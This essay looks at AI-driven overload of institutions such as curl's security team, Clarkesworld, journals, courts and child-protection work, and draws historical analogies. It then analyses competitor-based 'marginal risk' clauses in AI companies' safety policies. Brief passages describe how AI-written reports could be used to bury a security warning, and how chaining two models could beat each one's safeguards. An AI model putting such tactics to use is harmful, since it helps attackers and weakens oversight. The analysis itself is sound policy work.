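The volunteers and employees who maintain curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, have faced both kinds of flood. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, thinks there may be 30 billion copies in use, so people report possible security flaws to a team that checks them. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) described a team of seven getting three or four reports a week. Checking one could take from hours to several days.

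Many of the reports in 2025 were made up by AI. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Bans failed because anyone could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped, but not enough. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

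The invented reports had almost disappeared by the spring, but reports overall were arriving even faster. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that they were coming in at about twice the 2025 rate and that most were now very good. Ending the rewards may have helped reduce the junk, but more than two dozen other software projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend, so better AI tools probably explain much of the improvement.

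Good reports can be harder to cope with than bad ones because the team can't dismiss them. They also take longer to check, as Stenberg (2026) notes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. By May he was working more than ever, and he writes in *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time.

The project then refused all vulnerability reports for July. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg says the team recovered and caught up on neglected work. No emergency arose, though he did not yet know whether attackers had gained anything.

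The relief was temporary. Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October 2026 describes several days with about ten new reports each, roughly twenty times the rate of a year earlier. If each report took four hours, a guess for illustration, a week at that rate would require seven people working 40 hours each. The project now handles all but the most serious flaws in public so that outsiders can help. Stenberg (2026) accepts in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws.

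AI has also made curl safer, because the maintainers fix the flaws they confirm, though they have struggled to keep up. As of May, nobody had found a very serious flaw since 2023.

### A magazine that reopened

The American science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* used to accept stories all year round. Before ChatGPT, it received about ten plagiarized stories a month, according to Newser's *Sci-Fi Publisher Overwhelmed With AI Submissions*. Its editor, Neil Clarke, banned about 120 people in January 2023 and more than 500 in the first 20 days of February. By then, 38% of submissions were spam, and he stopped accepting stories.

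When 38% of submissions are spam, the total is 61% larger than it would be without the spam. If genuine stories had been taking up 70% of the readers' time (an invented figure) and each spam submission took as long to handle as a genuine one, the readers would have needed 113% of the time they had.

The magazine reopened in March 2023 and received 14,805 submissions in 2025, not counting the AI-written stories that led to bans, according to Clarke (2026) in *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*. Software now sends suspicious stories to a separate queue, which Clarke reads himself so that his other readers can concentrate on the rest. When the software flags a genuine story by mistake, its author waits a few hours to a couple of weeks longer. The magazine has published some of these stories. Clarke says the system has withstood surges much worse than the one that forced the magazine to close.

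This is close to a full recovery, but it has taken a large amount of extra work from Clarke. The time he spends on AI submissions has also interrupted the magazine's short submission periods for stories in other languages, so writers who would have used them have lost an opportunity even though the magazine is publishing as much as before.

### More papers for the same reviewers

In peer review, researchers check each other's work, usually without pay, before a journal publishes it. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examined all 6,957 papers submitted to the journal *Organization Science* between January 2021 and February 2026. Submissions rose by 42% after the release of ChatGPT, and papers with a lot of AI-written text accounted for nearly all of the increase. Editors rejected almost all of these papers, many before they reached a reviewer. This has protected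 the reviewers so far, but Gartenberg and colleagues, who edit the journal, warn that "the humans are getting tired".

Submissions seem to be growing fastest at the journals least able to cope. In *Is Growth Always Good News?*, Dahl (2026) reports that submissions through ScholarOne, a system Dahl manages, were 33% higher in early 2026 than a year before. They rose by 81% at the smallest journals, which often rely on part-time or volunteer editors, and by 20% at the largest. These figures can't show how much of the growth came from AI.

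Peer review was under strain before AI. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites industry data showing that reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and only 22% in 2024. But journals more than doubled the number of invitations over roughly the same period, so reviewers probably accepted about as many in total as before.

Editors have responded by rejecting more papers without sending them to reviewers. On ScholarOne, these "desk rejections" rose by 72% between 2022 and 2025, while all decisions rose by 43%. An editor may spend only 10 to 15 minutes on a desk rejection. A blog post, *desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity* (2026), points out that unusual papers are more likely to fail this quick check, although they may be more useful than conventional ones.

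### Institutions that can't close

A court has to keep accepting cases, unlike a magazine, which can stop accepting stories for a month. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. ChatGPT can invent a citation in seconds, but the judge and the other side may spend much longer looking for the case.

A fine works like a charge for filing junk, but the court imposes it only after losing time on the filing. Fines also deter lawyers, who have a licence to protect, more than people who expect to go to court only once. Stricter limits on filing would keep out some people with good claims, including those who could not have written to a court without AI.

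Delays can do far more damage when police are trying to find an abused child. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that gets images of child sexual abuse removed from the internet, found 3,440 AI-made abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Investigators use new images to identify victims, so a realistic fake can send them looking for a child who does not exist. They may also dismiss a real child as a fake. Software that recognizes copies of known images saves police and charities a lot of work, but it can't recognize an image that AI has just made.

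The count measures how quickly the material has grown, but not how much police time it has taken or how many rescues it has delayed. AI images of a real, recognizable child harm that child directly, even if the police can handle the extra reports. Charging for reports or refusing them would leave children in danger, so these institutions mainly have to rely on better filters and more staff.

### Can AI do the reading too?

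AI can make an overloaded institution better if it speeds up checking more than it speeds up writing. Suppose an office is using 90% of its capacity, submissions rise by half and AI doubles the number it can handle. The office then uses 67.5% of its capacity and averages about two cases instead of nine.

There is good evidence that AI can review research papers quickly. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI system took less than a day to review the 22,977 papers that went to full review, at a cost of under $1 each. In a survey, authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews useful in 54% of responses and not useful in 20%. But in about half of their responses, reviewers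 and senior organizers said the AI had missed something a person would probably have caught.

AI reviews also did well in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists rated individual criticisms of 82 papers. GPT-5.2, now several releases old, scored higher overall than the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. Lack of ability is therefore no longer the main reason to doubt that AI could ease reviewers' workload.

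However, the AAAI conference used AI to add a review of each paper, not to replace any human reviewers. It recruited more than 28,000 reviewers and organizers, nearly three times as many as the year before, and gave them the AI review to read as well. Authors got more feedback, but reviewers had no less work.

AI has had mixed effects on the workload at curl as well. AI tools check proposed changes to its code and catch some flaws before anyone has to report them. But in November 2026, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl's maintainers 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. After days of work, the maintainers confirmed five and found that another 36 were ordinary bugs (Stenberg 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Some reports included usable fixes, but more often people had to write their own, and 11 of the reported bugs were still unresolved almost two weeks later.

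Achim's mathematical model of peer review suggests that AI's effect depends on whether editors can see a paper's quality directly. Long, ambitious papers used to take more effort than most weak researchers would make, so editors could judge quality partly by that effort. Once AI makes such papers easy to produce, weak researchers can imitate strong ones. In the model, this can eventually reduce both the knowledge that reviewers confirm and the time they are willing to give. If editors can see quality directly, making research easier never reduces either and may increase both. So AI that reliably sorts good papers from bad ones could relieve the overload, while AI that only adds comments to every paper might not.

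Genuine applicants also lose when effort stops being a sign of quality. Achim cites evidence that AI made tailored job applications less informative, so employers became worse at identifying stronger workers. At *Organization Science*, Gartenberg and colleagues found that newcomers and researchers at institutions outside English-speaking countries were the most likely to use AI for writing. Using it did not improve their chances and may have reduced them. A filter that rejects anything that looks AI-written would disproportionately reject these groups' papers, including those that report good research.

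### How overload feeds itself

Overload compounds when it tires staff. If an office is running at 90% of capacity and its staff get 5% less done because they are tired, it is then running at about 95%, and the average number of open cases doubles from 9 to 18 even though submissions haven't increased.

Careless checking can also attract more work. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) describes a cycle in which less reliable reviews encourage people to submit weaker papers, and the extra papers make reviews even worse. Suppose, for illustration, that every ten extra papers led to five more. An initial ten would eventually become 20.

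Some reviewers cope by using AI themselves. Organization Science's *More Versus Better, Part III* reports some AI involvement in over 30% of the journal's reviews. *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) cites an estimate that AI very likely wrote 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a large AI conference.

*Fighting Fire with Fire* warns that reviewers who rely on similar AI systems will make similar mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing a serious error in a paper. If they work independently, all three miss it less than 1% of the time. If they all adopt the verdict of one AI system with the same 20% chance of missing it, all three miss it 20% of the time. Anyone who learned which errors the AI overlooks could get papers with those errors past all three.

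A backlog of security reports helps attackers more directly. Suppose a team checks five reports a day and has 50 waiting. If it takes them in order, it won't reach a new warning about a dangerous flaw for ten days, and criminals who know about the flaw can use it in the meantime. They could also have AI write another 50 plausible reports and submit them before anyone warns the team, which would give them ten more days.

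## What happened when earlier technologies reached problems that were already severe?

Nobody knows yet how far AI will overload courts, journals and security teams, but the effects of some older technologies can be traced over decades. The cotton gin, the cigarette-rolling machine, email, illegally made fentanyl and cryptocurrency each made one step of an existing problem much easier, and the problem grew. Photo retouching and home printers also made it easier to fake photographs and banknotes, but the fakes did less damage than people had feared.

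### The cotton gin and American slavery

The 1790 census counted 697,681 enslaved people, almost 18% of the US population. Four years later Eli Whitney patented his cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from the seeds.

Before the cotton gin, a person could clean about one pound of cotton a day, according to Searchable Museum's *King Cotton*. Olmstead and Rhode (2008), in *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy*, cite an estimate that a worker picked about 50 pounds a day in 1800. Only about a third of that weight was fibre, so one day's picking took one person roughly 17 days to clean.

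The cotton gin saved labour in cleaning cotton but increased the demand for enslaved workers. Cheaper cleaning let planters profit from growing far more cotton, which people still had to plant and pick by hand. Macmillan's *Technology, Cotton, and Slaves* gives US production as 3,135 bales in 1790, 73,145 in 1800 and 731,452 in 1830. As the gin spread, slavery expanded into the interior of the South and the lower Mississippi valley. By 1860 there were 3,953,760 enslaved people in the United States.

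That number alone does not show that the gin was responsible, because the whole US population grew faster and the enslaved share fell to under 13%. Prices are better evidence. Olmstead and Rhode report that from 1804 to 1860 the enslaved population grew by 2.4% a year, while the price of an enslaved man of prime working age rose by 1.9% a year after inflation. At that rate the price almost tripled. A larger enslaved population would normally have lowered the price, so planters' demand must have grown faster than the enslaved population.

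The price of enslaved people was rising before the cotton gin, but the lasting increase seems to have come in the cotton era. Mancall, Rosenbloom and Weiss found in *Slave Prices and the Economy of South Carolina, 1722-1809* that prices began climbing in the 1760s, mainly because of rice. But in *Slave Prices in the Lower South, 1722-1815*, they found that inflation-adjusted prices had hardly changed between the 1720s and the 1810s.

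The gin was one of several causes of the growth in cotton production. New spinning and weaving machines in Britain created much of the demand for cotton. The amount an enslaved worker picked in a day also quadrupled between 1801 and 1862. Olmstead and Rhode attribute this increase mostly to better cotton varieties, while the historian Edward Baptist attributes it to increasingly brutal discipline.

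Debt law also mattered, according to *Credit Market Discipline and Capitalist Slavery in Antebellum South Carolina* (2017). Creditors could seize a planter's land and the people he enslaved, so indebted planters had to keep growing a crop they could sell. South Carolina's governor said in 1841 that cotton was unprofitable there at 8 cents a pound. The price stayed below that for all but one year of the 1840s, and the state's cotton output almost doubled.

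Some historians also doubt that cleaning had limited cotton production as much as the usual story suggests. The gin probably removed one important limit on an industry that other changes were already pushing to expand. Picking then became the main limit, and planters responded by buying more enslaved people and forcing more work out of them.

### A machine that rolled cigarettes

Americans used plenty of tobacco in the nineteenth century, but they mostly chewed it, took it as snuff, or smoked it in pipes and cigars. The CDC, the US public health agency, says cigarettes became a major product when machines began making them. Until then, skilled workers rolled three or four a minute by hand, which Family Tree Magazine says limited the business. James Bonsack patented a rolling machine in 1881, and by the late 1880s it rolled cigarettes 40 times as fast as a skilled worker.

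The average American adult smoked about 54 cigarettes a year in 1900 and more than 4,300 in 1963. A slow rise in lung cancer followed. The National Cancer Institute's *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 8* (2020) recounts how Alton Ochsner, then a medical student, was called to watch the autopsy of a man who had died of the disease. His professors said he would probably never see another case. As a young surgeon, he saw six cases in one year, all in men who had smoked heavily.

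Four studies clearly linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, almost 70 years after Bonsack patented his cigarette-rolling machine. The US Tobacco Atlas' *Trends in cigarette consumption and lung cancer mortality rates by sex* shows that lung cancer deaths among men rose decades after smoking did. Anyone who looked for extra lung cancer deaths in 1900 would have found almost none and could have concluded that the machine was harmless.

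In the United States, smoking has caused roughly one death for every million cigarettes. A machine that made 120 a minute for ten hours a day would have made a million cigarettes in two weeks. The ratio is only a rough guide to the 1880s, because it comes from people who smoked heavily for most of their lives.

Smoking also grew because manufacturers advertised heavily, matches became safer and cheaper, milder tobacco made the smoke easier to inhale, and two world wars introduced millions of soldiers to cigarettes. But these changes could not have raised consumption to 4,300 cigarettes a year for the average adult if people had still been rolling them at four a minute.

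Smoking is an imperfect example of a severe problem getting worse, because lung cancer was rare at the start. The existing problem was widespread tobacco use, and total tobacco sales would have been a poor guide to the later rise in lung cancer. Someone who switched from a pipe to cigarettes might have bought no more tobacco but inhaled much more smoke.

### Spam, and what happened when some of it disappeared

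People received unwanted advertising long before email, but every leaflet cost money to print and deliver. Suppose an advertiser makes $50 on each sale. If a letter costs 50 cents, one letter in 100 has to lead to a sale for the advertiser to break even. If an email costs a thousandth of a cent, one in five million is enough. (These prices are invented.)

By early 2009, about 76% of emails were spam, according to figures from the security company Symantec that eWeek reported.

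A few months earlier, a shutdown had tested what was limiting the volume of spam. Much of it came from botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. On 11 November 2008, two internet providers disconnected McColo, a Californian company that hosted the control servers of several large botnets. The infected computers stopped receiving orders almost immediately.

After McColo went offline, Spamhaus, an organization that tracks spammers, saw about 60% fewer attempts to deliver spam. McColo briefly got back online through another provider, and its botnets began sending again until that provider cut it off too. The drop in spam was therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence.

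Removing a small number of servers reduced spam, so its volume had depended on those servers and was not fixed by how much advertising people would tolerate. But spammers could replace the servers. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) reports that volumes started rising again within two weeks and returned to their old level after four months. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found fewer spammers than before but just as much spam, so the remaining spammers must have been sending more each.

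Even so, if spam fell by 60% and then recovered steadily over four months, the shutdown prevented about five weeks' worth of spam at the previous rate.

People may not have noticed the full drop in spam. Reports of its size ranged from 5% to 90%, and Spamhaus thought the low figures probably came from companies that counted only what was left after their first filters. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, found a similar pattern at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. One of its simplest filters, which rejected messages to addresses that did not exist, could block 900,000 messages in a day before the shutdown and blocked about 50,000 afterwards. Much of the spam that vanished was the kind that crude filters already caught.

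For the same reason, the volume of spam grew more than the harm it caused. A message that a filter deletes uses some computing power but doesn't waste anyone's time. Email enormously increased the volume of unwanted advertising, but filters kept the amount people had to read from rising nearly as much.

### Fentanyl and ransomware

The opioid epidemic in the United States was already severe in 2013, when about 25,000 people died of opioid overdoses. Fentanyl and similar synthetic opioids were involved in about 3,000 of those deaths. By 2022 opioid deaths had risen to about 82,000, and these drugs were involved in roughly 74,000 of them.

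Fentanyl is about 50 times as strong as heroin, and chemists can make it without a poppy harvest. A smuggler could supply as many doses with one kilogram of fentanyl as with 50 kilograms of heroin. Deaths could rise even if the number of drug users didn't, because each dose was more likely to kill. Dealers mixed fentanyl unevenly into heroin and fake pills, and buyers often couldn't tell how much they were taking.

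The severity of the existing opioid problem helped fentanyl spread. Years of heavy prescribing had left many people dependent on opioids, and some turned to heroin when pills became harder to get or misuse, so fentanyl sellers already had potential customers. But cheap supply alone did not determine the number of deaths, which fell to about 55,000 in 2024 while fentanyl was still cheap. Researchers disagree about how much of the decline was due to overdose treatment, a weaker drug supply or fewer people at risk.

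The difficulty of collecting ransoms once held back ransomware. Victims of an early version in 1989 were told to mail $189 to a post office box in Panama. Payment by mail was slow, and the police could watch the box. From 2013, criminals increasingly demanded Bitcoin, which victims anywhere could send within minutes and no bank could reverse. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that victims paid more than $1 billion in 2023.

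Before cryptocurrency, criminals could already write software that locked files, and companies already had files they would pay to recover. Cryptocurrency gave criminals a practical way to collect the ransoms, and later to collect money from investment scams. Ransomware also grew because gangs rented their software to other criminals and governments left those gangs alone. Payments fell to roughly $800 million in 2024, as police disrupted some of the largest gangs and more victims refused to pay, so an easy way to collect ransoms did not make further growth inevitable.

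### Fake presidents in 1912

Photographers began altering pictures in the 1840s, and by the end of the century newspapers did it routinely. In 1911 tourists in Washington could buy a fake photograph of themselves standing next to President Taft. A government lawyer ordered the trade to stop, although no law forbade it.

The joke became more serious when police caught a man wanted for people trafficking who had reportedly used one of these pictures to gain his victims' trust. Pessimists Archive's *The 1912 War on Fake Photos* describes what followed. On 29 July 1912, Senator Henry Cabot Lodge introduced a bill against making, selling or showing a fraudulent photograph of anyone without their permission. Offenders would have faced up to six months in jail or a fine of up to $1,000. A photography magazine objected that the bill would expose photographers and publishers to endless blackmail by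 lawsuit. The Senate apparently never voted on it, and shops were soon selling fakes of the next president, Woodrow Wilson.

Kapoor and Narayanan, in their review for the Knight First Amendment Institute, use the bill to show that people have feared this for more than a century. The precedent supports them in one respect, since elections continued after altered photographs became common.

Nobody counted the faked photographs or measured what they did, so no figures show that the harm stayed small. But a faked picture needed somebody to publish it, and publishing standards changed. In the 1880s many news photographers saw nothing wrong with improving a picture. Over the following decades their profession came to treat it as cheating, which gave readers some reason to trust what a newspaper printed. Complaints could also stop a fake without a law. Dominion (1912), a New Zealand newspaper, reported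 that a fake picture of Theodore Roosevelt chatting to the driver of a coal wagon was withdrawn from sale after he objected that the meeting had never happened.

Those protections didn't help people whose pictures were never meant for a newspaper. Pessimists Archive found reports of a Chicago gang arrested in 1891 for selling fake nudes of society women, and of another gang using indecent trick photographs for blackmail in 1905. Blackmail can work without publication, and even with an unconvincing fake, if the victim is afraid of what others might believe. Faked photographs could therefore seriously harm the women in them even if they were only a minor problem for elections.

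### Banknotes from a home printer

*Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (National Research Council, 1993) reported that counterfeiters in the early 1990s made about 90% of fake US banknotes by lithography, a printing method that usually required a professional. Copiers and computer printers still produced only a small share, according to the same report. Authorities detected $208.7 million in counterfeits in fiscal year 1994. The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, put this at less than a thousandth of the currency in circulation.

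Home printers then let almost anyone try counterfeiting. Arrests over notes made on inkjet and laser printers rose from 37 in 1995 to 4,500 in 2000, according to *Counterfeit Currency, Technology and the Manufacture*. More police attention may explain some of that 120-fold increase, but counterfeiters did change their methods. *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (National Research Council, 2007) reports that the share of shut-down counterfeiting operations that used digital equipment rose from under 20% in 1995 to 93% in 2001.

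Only about 40% of the counterfeit notes detected in 2002 were made digitally, according to the official *Deterrence Fact Sheet*. There were many new counterfeiters, but each printed only a few notes. By 2013, printers accounted for nearly 60% of the $88.7 million in fake notes that the authorities recovered in the United States (Nextgov's *How Inkjet Printers Are Changing the Art of Counterfeit Money* (2014)).

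Losses from counterfeit money grew far less than the number of people trying to make it. Judson (2025) reports in *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation* that people in the United States accepted $39.7 million in fake notes in 2000 and $102 million in 2023, an increase of about 45% after inflation. The amount of genuine currency more than quadrupled over roughly the same period, so fakes became a smaller share of all cash. The 2023 losses were about 30 cents per person. Total losses from credit card fraud in 2021 were more than 100 times as large as the 2023 counterfeiting total.

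Judson's series on losses begins in 2000, after the first rush of home printing, so it may leave out an earlier jump. Records from the Federal Reserve's machines begin in 1996 and show fake $100 notes becoming steadily rarer, from 57 per million that year to 8 per million in 2023. But shops and banks catch most home-printed notes before they reach those machines.

Printing was only part of the work. A counterfeiter also has to hand each note to someone in person, and whoever accepts it loses money. Suppose someone can print 1,000 fake $20 notes in an evening but dares to pass only 20 a day. A printer twice as fast would save half an evening, but passing the notes would still take 50 days.

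According to the National Research Council, shops and banks catch the vast majority of home-made counterfeit notes at or near the till, and few change hands more than once. Large professional operations can make better notes, but they also have trouble passing them. Judson explains that they have to spread the notes ever more widely, because a business that has lost money on one batch becomes suspicious of the next.

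The government also made the remaining step harder by adding watermarks, security threads and colour-changing ink, and by teaching the public to look for them. Judson thinks the new designs account for at least part of the decline in fakes relative to genuine cash. Some of the decline may also have happened because thieves found card fraud more rewarding, in which case that part of the decline did not make people safer from fraud.

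Judson cites economic models in which counterfeiting settles at either a very low or a very high level, depending on how hard the notes are to copy and check. She warns that the low level lasts only while the government keeps improving the notes and educating the public. If it had kept the 1990 designs, home printers might have led to much more counterfeiting.

### What a list of disasters can prove

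Any one of the five cases that got worse is enough to refute the claim that a severe problem cannot deteriorate further. But these cases are famous because they got worse, so they don't show how often this happens.

Suppose 100 technologies each made some activity involved in a severe problem cheaper, and ten of them made the problem much worse. A writer looking for five disasters would easily find them whether there were ten or 60. The writer would also tend to pick the largest, which would exaggerate how bad the typical case is.

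Collections of false alarms have the same weakness. Pessimists Archive specializes in old fears about new technology, so a reader is more likely to find a panic there that came to nothing than a warning that people should have heeded. Faked photographs and home-printed money came to mind, much as the cotton gin did, because each makes a good story.

For a fair estimate, researchers would have to choose the problems and the technologies before looking at what happened. They could take every crime or cause of death with reliable records since, say, 1950, and list the technologies that made some part of it much easier. They would still have to separate the effects of each technology from those of changes in law, prices and demand, which can be so hard that researchers still argue about the cotton gin after two centuries of study.

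### What set the two groups apart

In nearly every case something still stood in the way after the cheap step. What mattered was how easily people could get past it.

| Technology | What became cheap | What stood in the way afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton gin | Cleaning cotton | Labour for picking, which planters could buy |
| Rolling machine | Making cigarettes | Demand, which advertising and addiction increased |
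| Email | Sending an advertisement | Filters, which stopped much of it |
| Fentanyl | Making and smuggling strong doses | Very little, because dealers already had customers |
| Cryptocurrency | Collecting a ransom | Backups, police action and victims who refused to pay |
| Photo retouching | Making a false picture | Finding a trusted publisher |
| Home printer | Printing a banknote | Handing each note to someone who might check it |

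The people who could stop the harm also differed in how much reason they had to do so. A shopkeeper who takes a fake $20 note loses $20, and can avoid the loss by checking the note. A newspaper that publishes something fake can lose its readers' trust. Planters, by contrast, profited from the harm they did, and the law denied enslaved people almost any means of resisting. Smokers went decades without knowing what cigarettes were doing to them, and many people who took fentanyl didn't know they had taken it.

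Spam falls between the two groups. The number of messages was disastrous, but email providers had the means and a commercial reason to filter them, so spam was closer to the counterfeit banknotes when measured by the time people spent reading it.

Which problems grew did not depend on their earlier severity in the way the saturation argument would predict. Slavery and the opioid epidemic were already terrible, and both grew. Counterfeiting stayed small, but it had started small, at less than a thousandth of the currency. None of the seven cases is a clear example of a severe harm that had reached its ceiling and stayed there when a new technology arrived.

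## If similar AI systems are already available, does one more add anything?

The cotton gin, the rolling machine and the home printer each made a step cheap for the first time. But a new AI system often arrives when several others can already do the same work, so its developer can argue that anyone who wants to misuse it would otherwise use another. Zuckerberg's comparison with Google is one form of this argument. Several AI companies have put a stronger form into their safety policies, where it can affect how well they protect a model.

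### Comparing a model with what people already have

In their 2024 paper on openly released models, Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for working out what a model adds to a risk. A researcher first describes the attack and the likely attackers, then asks how serious the problem already is and how well existing defences work. The last three steps are to give evidence of what the model adds, consider how easily defenders could respond, and state the assumptions.

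Kapoor and colleagues tried the steps on two problems and got opposite answers. They judged that the added risk from software that finds security flaws was low, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use AI too. But they found that open models added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people, made without their consent. Photoshop had made these images possible for years, and a single bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000, but someone could adapt an open model to depict a particular person, and people with no editing skills could then use it. So a new system can add risk even when an older tool can do the same thing, if the older tool takes much more skill or time.

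In February 2024, they gave security flaws a low rating, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. At the time, they knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to exploit such flaws. By autumn 2026, attackers were connecting hacking software to cheap open models, so the comparison needs redoing.

Comparing a model with existing tools is often sensible. If a chatbot only repeats what Wikipedia says about a disease, blocking those answers protects nobody and frustrates students. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that safety policies are especially valuable when a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". It is also easier to estimate what a model adds than the total risk of a catastrophe that has never happened, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*,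 a review for the research organization GovAI.

The six steps aren't enough to decide whether to release a model, though. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the steps leave out the benefits of release and any dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### A baseline that moves

Chen and Alaga's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates two baselines that companies often confuse. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the riskiest models already available. A model that looks dangerous compared with a world without modern AI can look harmless compared with one that already has those models.

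Suppose each new release makes some harm 2% more likely than the previous one did. The table shows this invented series measured against each baseline.

| Release | Added risk compared with the previous release | Added risk compared with the world before the series |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2% | 2% |
| 5th | 2% | 10% |
| 10th | 2% | 22% |
| 35th | 2% | 100% |

Suppose each new model raises the risk by 2% over the models already available. A company that would withhold a model only if it raised the risk by 5% over existing models would never stop releasing them, even though the risk would roughly double by the 35th release. Five companies that each released seven models a year would reach that point in a year. If the limit were instead 20% above the original level of risk, the tenth release would exceed it.

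The fixed baseline also has a weakness, because it counts the risk added by the first nine developers against the tenth. Blocking the tenth release would still leave the risk 19.5% higher than at the start. The moving baseline measures what this release changes, while the fixed one measures how far the whole series has raised the risk. Chen and Alaga want companies to say which baseline they use and to prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable.

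Companies have not been consistent about what they compare a new model's risk with. Anterola and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities specifies a comparison with a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's thresholds specify no comparison. Ziosi and colleagues note that most mature safety-critical industries check risk against predefined criteria and a stable baseline. If the baseline moves with each release, total risk can rise without anyone noticing.

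### What six companies' policies said

By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published safety policies for their most advanced models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred explicitly or implicitly to competitors' models.

| Company | What its policy said in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
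| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | It might relax security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | A model is critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including open models |
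| Amazon | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools |

The count of six includes both strong and weak statements. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described circumstances in which they might protect a model less. Microsoft and Amazon only described how they measure risk, and Amazon's "existing tools" may not include other companies' models.

Other industries also compare new systems with old ones, but usually to keep standards up. European transport regulators apply the principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower safety measures because a competitor's planes had killed more people.

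### When attackers would simply go elsewhere

Suppose one company has released a model that will help with a biological weapon, and a second company is considering removing safeguards from an equally capable model. According to Williams and colleagues, removing them does not raise the risk of misuse only if attackers know about the first model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing by using both. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

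A hypothetical group of 100 would-be attackers shows why awareness and switching matter. Sixty know that the rival's model will help them, and 50 of those take the trouble to use it. The other 50 attackers try the second company's better-known model, whose safeguards block them. If that company removes its safeguards, the number who get help doubles from 50 to 100, even though the rival's model already offered the same help.

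Combining models can matter even more. Suppose an attack has two steps. One model gives an attacker a 90% chance of completing the first step and a 10% chance of completing the second, while another model does the reverse. Either model alone gives a 9% chance of success, but using each for the step it is good at gives 81%. (The numbers in both examples are invented.)

These conditions concern deliberate misuse. Accidents depend much more directly on the number of users. If a chatbot without safeguards gives seriously harmful health advice once in a million conversations, a company with 10 million conversations a day will cause ten cases daily. If a second company with 90 million conversations a day removes the same safeguards, it will add another 90. Its users were not looking for a dangerous chatbot and would not have gone to the first company to find one.

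A company would also have to know how capable and how well protected the rival's model is. Companies keep some safeguards secret and have trouble testing even their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while it was still working out whether the model had reached the threshold that required them. A company under pressure to cut costs has a motive to overestimate the capabilities of a rival's model and underestimate its safeguards.

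### What Anthropic and OpenAI say now

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the first version had committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The July 2026 version no longer has the clause about lowering safeguards to match a competitor. But the company now distinguishes what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

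The policy still allows "marginal risk analysis", the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the risks that other systems unavoidably pose. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on this argument, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument is a major reason for going ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic also says it will acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total.

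Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models if necessary when it has a clear lead, or when every competitor at that level has strong safeguards and its own are weaker. It makes no such promise when a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is when the argument about competitors matters most, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations.

Opinions differ on how large a change this was. Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the rewrite, says Anthropic had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the result "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

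The policy uses a fixed baseline in at least one place. A model meets its threshold for help with new kinds of chemical and biological weapons if a team using the model could do without rare experts it would otherwise need. The policy's example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so a later model can't count as below the threshold merely because other recent models offer the same help.

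The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to change its safeguards once it confirms that a rival has released a high-risk system without comparable ones. The change must not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must announce it and stay more protective than the rival. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 10%, OpenAI could reduce its figure to 11% and still be more protective. How far OpenAI could weaken its safeguards therefore depends mostly on what counts as a meaningful increase.

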